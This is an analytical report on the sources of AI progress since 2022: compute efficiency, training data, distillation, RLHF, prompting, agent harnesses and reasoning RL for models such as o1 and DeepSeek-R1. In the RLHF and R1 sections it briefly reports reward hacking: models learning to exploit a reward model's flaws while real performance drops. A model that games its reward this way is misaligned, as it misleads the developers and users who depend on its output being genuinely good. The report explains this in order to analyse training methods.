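The later estimates in the table are higher than the earlier ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that efficiency began to grow faster. The early estimates concern image classification and text prediction, while the later ones use benchmark scores that also reflect post-training. The ranges also overlap, and the one for text prediction between 2012 and 2023 extends up to 6.4x a year.

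Part of the recent gain may be specific to certain subjects. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute on MMLU-Pro but 11 times more on a set of hard mathematics problems, whereas a general improvement in pre-training should have helped both more evenly. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

With k at 4, the ECI gains that compute doesn't explain correspond to efficiency growth of 1.6x a year before April 2024 and about 10x a year afterward. But these gains also include the effects of reasoning training, extra inference compute and anything else the equation omits, so they aren't evidence that pre-training itself improved faster.

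GPT-4.5 is a better test because it was a very large model without reasoning training. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute for it as for GPT-4, compute alone would account for about 9 of the 12 ECI points between the two models with k at 4, and for all of them with k at 6.5. Even with the lower value, the remaining points would correspond to only a twofold gain in efficiency over the nearly two years between their releases. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 may have been unusually inefficient, and a single model is limited evidence. Still, if pre-training had become several times more efficient across the industry, some of that gain should have appeared in OpenAI's largest model without reasoning training.

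### What the laboratories do not publish

Leading developers keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders cannot retrain their models to test those methods. Outsiders can still compare how much compute different models needed to reach the same capability, but for closed models they must estimate the training compute. If a developer used a third of the compute that outsiders assume, its methods are three times as efficient as they appear.

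Developers can differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. These gaps may reflect better data, fine-tuning or training on another model's output as well as better algorithms, and the study can't separate these causes.

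An important secret method is therefore possible, but it doesn't explain the break well. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released record-setting models between May and December 2024, so each would have needed the same secret, or an equally valuable one, within a few months. Amodei could see the unpublished work of at least one of these companies when he made his 2025 guess of about 4x a year. His guess is higher than most of the historical estimates, but well below the 9x to 18x needed for efficiency alone to explain the speed-up.

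## More and better training data

Better training text can raise measured efficiency even if model designs stay the same. Since GPT-2, developers have used more text, chosen it more carefully and increasingly had other models or paid experts write it. Only the more careful selection and the specially written text can add much to what training compute already explains.

### Dataset size

Epoch AI estimates that the datasets used to train language models have grown 3.7x a year. The table lists some well-known models, and its last column gives the yearly growth since the row above. The last figure comes from DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

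| Model | Dataset size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 11 billion | |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 370 billion | 15x |
| Chinchilla (March 2022) | 1.4 trillion | 2.1x |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 15 trillion | 3.2x |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | 36 trillion | 2.3x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | none |

The counts are only roughly comparable. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's figures, describes them as counts of unique data but gives the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. According to *Motif 3* (2026), that model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any other scheme its developers tried.

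Datasets grew about 4x a year from GPT-2 to GLaM in December 2021, and 3.4x a year from GLaM to Qwen3. Since then, the disclosed totals have hardly grown. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a list of open models, lists about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 and no larger total up to February 2026. Epoch AI does list 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day, so the larger figure deserves little weight. The closed models of 2026 may have used far more text than the open ones, but there are no public figures to confirm this.

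Training data adds to progress beyond the effect of compute only if the text is better or its amount is better matched to the size of the model, as it was after the Chinchilla correction. Even a surge in tokens would not be a separate cause of faster progress, because estimates of training compute already include every extra token.

### How developers choose text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of it is navigation menus, advertising and spam. OpenAI filtered the web for GPT-2 by taking only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. A public imitation of that dataset contains about 9 billion tokens, far too few to train a modern model.

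Developers now automate the work. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical process for a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Simple rules and trained classifiers discard poor pages. Deduplication removes copies, which waste compute and make the model more likely to memorise text. The developers then set the proportions of web text, code, science and other material, and repeat some scarce sources. Finally, they score documents by difficulty to control the order in which the model trains on them. Motif 3's developers also change the mix during training, starting with mostly ordinary web pages and then raising the share of science, mathematics, code and synthetic questions.

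The best mix of training data can depend on the size of the training run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from an Abu Dhabi university, uses a data mix chosen by predicting benchmark scores at full scale instead of relying on scores from small trial runs. This method led to a mix with a lot of web text.

### What better selection is worth

To measure the value of a dataset, researchers train the same model on different data. In 2024, DataComp-LM fixed the training code and let researchers compete only on how they selected text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. For their own dataset, the organisers trained a small classifier to recognise clear explanations and answers to instructions, then kept roughly the top tenth of documents by its ranking. A model with 7 billion weights trained on this dataset scored 64% on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. That was 6.6 points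 more than the best earlier model with open data, with 40% less compute, which implies a saving of at least 1.7-fold. But the earlier model also had a different design, so some of the saving may not come from the data.

FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, gives a cleaner comparison. Researchers at Hugging Face had a Llama 3 model rate web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A small model trained on the filtered data needed about a tenth as many tokens to match the MMLU scores it reached when trained on two older datasets. Because the model size was the same, it also needed about a tenth of the compute. But MMLU tests school and university subjects, which the filter favours.

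*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a broader experiment that trained models with different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. It compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, the newest dataset cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. That is about 1.5x a year from data and 1.2x a year from everything else.

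These figures come from training runs at most about a thirty-thousandth the size of GPT-3's. Careful data selection may help small models more than it helps large ones, because small models have less capacity to spare for poor text. Many improvements to model design matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable, which small runs can't show. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a later dataset with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the imitation of GPT-2's dataset, probably because little of that material helps with the benchmarks' simple English questions.

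### Text written by models and experts

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. Meta used none from other language models to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By December, according to the tracker, synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the mix for Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4. Arcee's Trinity Large used 17 trillion tokens, and its data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens used for most of the K2-Horizon models are synthetic.

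Much of this is existing text that a model has rewritten. *From Data to Device* (2026) used a Qwen3 model to rewrite 84 billion tokens of German web text that a filter had classified as low quality, in the style of textbooks or blogs. A model with 2.7 billion weights trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. If this holds for large models, developers can use pages that they would otherwise discard. But the Qwen3 model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it may have added knowledge that the original pages lacked.

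Developers exclude some machine-written text from their training data. DeepSeek filters out bulk-generated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when models learn from other models' output. Synthetic text that a developer commissions is different because the developer can choose its subject and check it.

Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions, answers and worked solutions. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, two of the main suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. The essay suggests that spending on such work may be growing 3–4x a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says there isn't enough data to be sure. Much of this spending goes into post-training data, including people's judgments of which answer is better and tasks for RL.

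### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) supplies training material for another, usually smaller model (the student). An early example was DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's BERT. Epoch AI says that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and that training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT.

Distillation saves much more compute for followers than for leaders. Suppose training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3. A developer that can use somebody else's teacher needs 3 units, while one that has to build the teacher first needs 103 and ends up with a student slightly worse than the teacher. For example, the A.X K2 team used stronger open models to generate new synthetic data. People often suspect DeepSeek of distilling from GPT or Claude. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices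 and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek's report does not confirm this, though it describes distillation from the company's own models.

Distillation can therefore explain why cheap models catch up so quickly, but the ECI break is in the record score. A leading developer can still gain something by having its best model write many solutions and training on only those that pass a check, because these are better than what the model usually writes. This works best in mathematics and programming, where solutions are easy to check.

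### The dispute over data and algorithms

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that people credit algorithms with gains that come from data. Its main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. The essay attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training dataset, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test.

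The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 also had far more elaborate post-training than Llama 2, and the essay describes its own evidence as "theoretically just vibes". Better data also can't explain every estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but they measured how well models predict standard collections of text, which training on more exam-like material does little to improve. Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for part of that gain, did not vary the dataset in their experiments. One of them, Alex Fogelson, has since said that they don't claim data must account for the rest.

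K2-Horizon is an example of an efficiency gain that differences in data can't explain. Its developers trained two models on the same data, a conventional one with 32 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 5 billion weights for each token. The mixture-of-experts model scored within a few points of the conventional one on every benchmark, with roughly a seventh of the compute per token.

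A deeper objection is that data and algorithms can't be cleanly separated. A classifier that selects web pages for training is an algorithm, and the quality of synthetic text depends on the model that writes it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so every improvement in its play also improved its data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* calls the gains from data and recipe mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. The compute savings overlap, however. Separate gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from the recipe should multiply to about 44, but changing both together reduced the compute needed only about 15-fold. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination of data and recipe, data contributes a factor of 12 when it changes first and only about 4 when the recipe changes first. "Mostly data"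 would then be a reasonable description of small training runs only when the data changes first.

### The expected shortage

Some researchers expected data to slow progress in 2022–2026. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had worked as well as hand-picked sources and because models can learn from the same text several times. They estimated that there were around 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

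The largest disclosed datasets are still only about an eighth of that size. If they had kept growing 3.7x a year after Qwen3, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026. Instead they stopped growing, and developers used more synthetic text. This might mean that good text is already scarce, since most of the 300 trillion tokens would not pass a strict filter. Developers who filter strictly have to repeat what remains, and repeating it dozens of times works less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. Developers might also have found better uses for their compute. Bengio and colleagues still list data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

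The ECI record kept rising by about 14 points a year while the disclosed datasets did not grow, so a data shortage did not slow AI progress overall. It may have slowed progress from pre-training.

### Whether better data explains the break

Growth in the number of training tokens did not speed up in 2024, so it does not match the timing of the break. Better data selection fits the timing somewhat better, since DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu both appeared within months of the break. Synthetic text spread among open models soon afterwards. But these dates only show when researchers outside the leading labs published the methods, and OpenAI had already used a classifier to filter web pages for GPT-3 in 2020.

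A data gain of 1.5x a year is worth only 1.6 to 2.7 ECI points a year, depending on k, and because the 1.5x is an average for 2019–2025, it doesn't show whether the gain grew. The gain would have had to rise to between about 4.6x and 9x a year to supply the extra 7.2 points a year. A one-off tenfold saving like FineWeb-Edu's would be worth 9 to 15 points, enough for most of the extra progress in the two years after the break. The leading companies probably gained less, because they were already filtering their data and FineWeb-Edu's saving is measured against weaker public datasets.

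Progress was faster in mathematics and programming, which developers' datasets increasingly target, but RL would produce the same pattern. Better pre-training text should also have helped models without reasoning training, but GPT-4.5, which had no such training, gained little beyond what its extra compute would predict. Better data may still have helped indirectly. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* points out that RL works only if a model already succeeds some of the time, and text rich in mathematics and code makes such successes more likely.

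The essay also proposes training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, which would settle much of this. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* has done this for small runs. A decisive version would need a dataset from each year, to show whether the yearly gain from data jumped around 2024, and several scales, to show whether the jump holds in larger runs. It would also include synthetic text and test programming and hard mathematics separately. A grid of seven recipes and seven datasets at 10²² FLOP per run would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3, plus the compute for tuning. The leading companies could easily afford that, and only they have access to their own datasets, though K2-Horizon's developers have now published theirs, including the synthetic text.

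## Instruction training, prompting and tools from 2022

A pre-trained model may fail at a task it has the knowledge to do. GPT-3 learned to continue text, so it might respond to a request for a short story by writing more requests, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. From 2022, developers got more out of such models by training them to follow instructions, writing better prompts (the text a model receives as input) and connecting them to tools.

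This explanation fits the boundary between 2021 and 2022 better than any other. OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for customers on 27 January 2022, Google researchers published a paper on chain-of-thought prompting the same month, and ChatGPT followed in November. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because OpenAI had offered an earlier version of InstructGPT since January 2021.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that instruction training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This training used less than 2% as much compute and data as pre-training, so it could teach the model little that was new. These gains should stop once training has unlocked all the abilities a model already has.

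### Learning from human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Researchers call this instruction tuning. The dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer.
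3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and RL adjusted the language model towards answers with high scores.

Steps 2 and 3 make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training fits the scores to this equation:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. If answer A scores one unit higher than answer B, people should prefer A 73% of the time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs, so a modest amount of human work provides a lot of training data.

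The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model can learn to write answers that score well but that people dislike. To limit this, OpenAI penalised the language model for drifting too far from the version produced in step 1.

### What the preferences measure

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion weights, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. In log-odds, the better prompt closed about half of the gap without any further training, which supports OpenAI's view that GPT-3 already had much of the ability.

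These preferences measure how well people following OpenAI's guidelines thought an answer did what the prompt asked. InstructGPT was a real improvement on GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a text, it made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People who had not helped to produce the training data had similar preferences to those who had.

But the result does not show that the small model knew more than GPT-3 or could solve harder problems. Nearly half of the prompts were requests for open-ended writing, and only about 18% involved the classification and question answering that many benchmarks test. RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some ordinary pre-training into step 3.

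OpenAI trained ChatGPT by applying nearly the same method to a GPT-3.5 model and adding conversations in which contractors wrote both sides. This helped the model handle follow-up questions, but it was a small technical step. No model set a new record on the ECI between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) improved models' scores without further training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt and wrote out the reasoning for each. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

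This raised the score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The researchers also had models write a row of dots before the answer, or give their reasoning after it. Neither helped much, so the gain seems to come from working through the steps and not just from producing more text.

Chain-of-thought prompting worked only in large models. It lowered the score of PaLM's 8-billion-weight version from 4.9% to 4.1%. Moving from 62 billion to 540 billion weights raised the score from 9.6% to 17.9% with ordinary prompts, and from 29.9% to 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompts. The second gain is about 1.6 times as large in log-odds. A prompting method can therefore increase the return on compute, k, and keep adding to progress as models grow. However, this evidence comes from only one set of mathematics problems, and the method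 was already two years old when the pace changed in April 2024.

### Tools and agent software

A language model can only produce text, so developers connect it to software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it act. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Some harnesses also have the model plan its work first or check it at the end.

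Early improvements to this software made a large difference. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Lite with an early system that only looked up relevant text, and 28.3% with a later harness, CodeR.

### Converting the gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compares these different techniques by calculating a compute-equivalent gain for each. A technique has a gain of 5 if it improves a model's score as much as training the model with five times the compute would. The table lists some of the estimates.

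| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, less on other tests | 5x to 50x |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10x |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | No increase |
| LATS, an agent harness | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80x |
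| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | No increase |

Most of the techniques examined had a more than fivefold gain, and any extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. If a fivefold gain applied to every benchmark, it would add about 6 to 10 ECI points.

A compute-equivalent gain rarely applies to every benchmark. If InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain did, it would be worth 33 to 54 ECI points, but the record rose only 45 points in the four years from GLaM to Gemini 3 Pro. A gain can also be large because extra training compute does little for a particular task, so matching any other improvement would take an enormous amount of compute.

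Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their techniques look good. Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size. They found much smaller gains in newer models. They also suspect that combining techniques yields a smaller gain than their separate gains would suggest.

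### From InstructGPT to GPT-3.5

Epoch AI gives InstructGPT, from January 2022, 104.6 ECI points and GPT-3.5, from March 2022, 118.6. The difference is 14 points in seven weeks, almost as much as the record score now rises in a year.

Better post-training may have contributed, but these scores can't show how much. Their 90% intervals, 80 to 112 and 104 to 122, overlap. Both models had instruction training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. GPT-3.5 was also built on a different underlying model. A common estimate of its training compute, which Davidson and colleagues cite, is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times that of GPT-3. The extra compute alone would add 7 to 12 points.

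PaLM is a slightly better comparison. It came out in April 2022 without instruction training, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 114.6, four points below GPT-3.5. Instruction training might explain the gap, but so might PaLM's shortage of training data. The intervals for these two models also overlap.

### Tests of agent software in 2025 and 2026

On programming benchmarks, the choice of harness now seems to matter less than it did for GPT-4. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Changing the model has a larger effect. In the simple harness mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%.

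*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which three models attempted 642 tasks in each of three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. However, one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another harness. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower in harnesses designed for them than in mini-SWE-agent.

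Results from other kinds of work are mixed. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the choice of harness had only a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work. But on the biology tasks in *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a third harness, Latch.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require browsing and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions, scoring 28 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it. The simplest harness also had different tools from the others, and Starace ran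 all the models with reasoning switched off.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites another study, of ten models, in which better models gained less from the harness when repairing reported bugs but more in open-ended software work. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

A poor harness can hold back any model, so a large gap between harnesses doesn't show that agent software is speeding up progress. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% on a programming benchmark in one harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. Agent software would explain a faster pace only if the best harness added more each year than it had the year before.

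GPT-4's improvement on SWE-bench Lite is the clearest case of better software raising a model's score over time, and it came at about the right time to have contributed to the 2024 speed-up. But this evidence covers only programming. mini-SWE-agent gets good results while giving the model only a command line, which suggests that elaborate software now adds little to programming performance.

### One-time gains or continuing ones

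If developers unlocked most of their models' existing abilities in 2022, the resulting gains made progress faster before the April 2024 break, so the later speed-up looks smaller. The end of these gains might also have contributed to the stall after GPT-4.

To add the extra 7.2 ECI points a year, a new technique would have to appear every 11 to 17 months and improve results on every benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would. These gains would have to come on top of any similar gains that were already arriving before 2024.

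Davidson and colleagues argue that gains will continue because researchers have repeatedly improved on earlier techniques and larger models often benefit more from them. For example, some systems generate many solutions and use a second model to choose the best. Training that second model to check every reasoning step, rather than only the final answer, improved performance on a mathematics benchmark by about as much as using eight times more training compute. Davidson and colleagues accept that simpler techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, may give only one-time gains.

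The rate of progress in post-training is an open question, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. The essay's guess is that efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. That would be fast enough to explain the pace of progress since 2024, but it doesn't show whether efficiency used to improve more slowly.

Updates to existing models provide a rough test, because developers can release them without pre-training a new model. The table uses Epoch AI's scores.

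| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 118.6 (March 2022) | 117.2 (Turbo, November 2023) | −1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 125.8 (March 2023) | 121.9 (June 2023) | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 128.3 (May 2024) | 129.8 (November 2024) | +1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 (June 2024) | 134.1 (October 2024) | +4.1 |

The 2023 updates brought no measurable gain, although OpenAI already had instruction training, chain-of-thought prompting and tools. Both 2024 updates scored higher than the versions they replaced. All four score differences are within the margin of error, and the companies have not disclosed everything they changed, so this is weak evidence that post-training began to produce larger gains in 2024.

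If progress did speed up in 2024, instruction training is an unlikely reason. It should help most with everyday requests, but progress sped up most clearly in mathematics and programming. Chain-of-thought prompting fits those subjects better, but it came too early to explain a speedup in 2024, unless developers found a way to get much more out of it that year.

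## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning from 2024

In 2022, researchers got a model to write out its reasoning by changing the prompt. With o1, OpenAI began to train the reasoning itself. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), RL taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try something else when an approach failed. OpenAI published few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of how it was made.

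### How DeepSeek trained R1

The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. They gave it no example solutions. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a problem in mathematics, programming or logic and makes 16 separate attempts, each time writing its reasoning before its answer.
2. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. Attempts also earn a reward for using the required format, but nothing rewards the reasoning itself.
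3. The program compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

Step 3 uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

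RL depends on what the model can already do. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which helped it produce plausible solutions that RL could reinforce. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

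R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training without any instruction to reason at length, presumably because attempts that included checking were correct more often. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both the score and the average length jumped.

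R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then ran RL. They had the resulting model solve many more problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, and trained the base model on those plus 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. A second round of RL added rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

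The reasoning training took 147,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $294,000 to rent. DeepSeek had reported about 2.8 million hours for V3, so the reasoning training added only about 5% to that.

### Tasks that a computer can check

This kind of RL needs many problems and a reliable way to check the answers. Contest mathematics has both. For programming, DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems, but the official tests were not public, so it had an older model write programs that generated possible tests. It then threw out tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught incorrect solutions.

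DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt takes a long time. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary version of V3. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3.

When answers can't be checked automatically, a reward model can score them instead, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. Guo and colleagues saw the score from their helpfulness reward model rise while performance on programming contests fell. They used rewards from such models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of RL.

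Developers now train models on specially built tasks called RL environments. An environment might contain a software project, a request to add a feature, the tools the model may use and a test of whether the feature works. Start-ups sell environments to AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a January 2026 article based on interviews with 18 people from these start-ups and AI laboratories. More and better environments could keep improving models even if RL compute stopped growing, but leading companies disclose little about how many environments they use.

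### Inference compute as a separate input

The capability equation, C = a + k ln(T × A), has no term for how long a model works on a question. One can add it:

C = a + k ln(T × A) + j ln I

I is the inference compute per question, and j is how much capability rises with it. If I grows, capability rises even when training compute and efficiency stay the same.

Before reasoning training, extra inference compute helped little on hard mathematics. GPT-4o solved 9% of AIME problems with one attempt at each. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, the score rose only to 13%. o1 reached 74% with one much longer attempt at each problem. Taking the most common answer is a crude way to use compute, but the comparison suggests that RL made extra inference compute far more useful.

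Across many benchmarks, the effect is smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 3 ECI points when allowed to reason at length, and Epoch AI found that extended reasoning made its answers 10 to 20 times as long. That is 2 to 3 points for each tenfold increase in length. If this is typical, answers would have to become at least 250 times as long every year to supply the extra 7.2 points a year. Moving from short answers to long ones gives a substantial one-time gain.

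### The size of the first jump

OpenAI compared GPT-4o with an early version of o1 and the final o1. The table gives the share of questions each model solved in one attempt, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of human contestants each would have beaten. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 45% | 74% |
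| GPQA Diamond | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Physics questions in GPQA Diamond | 60% | 89% | 93% |
| Chemistry questions | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Biology questions | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Codeforces programming contests | 11 | 62 | 89 |

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI converted gains like these into training compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the GPQA Diamond scores of OpenAI's GPT models, which had no reasoning training, against their training compute. It then found where the curve reached the score of o1-high, o1 with its largest allowance for reasoning. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pre-training compute to reach that score. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models were mostly between 1 and 100 times, centred on about 10.

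The 9x estimate is rough, with errors in both directions. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, and the curve includes gains from those methods in the effect of compute. This overstates the effect of compute and makes the 9x too low. But reasoning training helps most on the kind of tests used here, so the figure is probably too high for capability in general. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no gain. Reasoning models also barely improved on ordinary ones at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. In addition, no one outside OpenAI knows whether o1 was built on GPT-4o.

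The ECI covers more kinds of test. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for related models released close together.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Difference in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024), 135.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025), 136.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 139.7 | 6.6 |
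| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 |

Four of the five differences are between about 6 and 8 points. A gain of 6.6 points corresponds to about 5 times as much training compute if k is 4, or 3 times as much if k is 6.5. Both estimates are well below 9 times, as expected from a broader set of tests.

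These pairs don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have improved in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect. DeepSeek's pair probably understates it, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on answers from an earlier reasoning model. Still, four companies got gains of similar size within a year, so there is better evidence for reasoning training as a cause than for any single change to pre-training or data.

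### Two trend lines that hardly overlap

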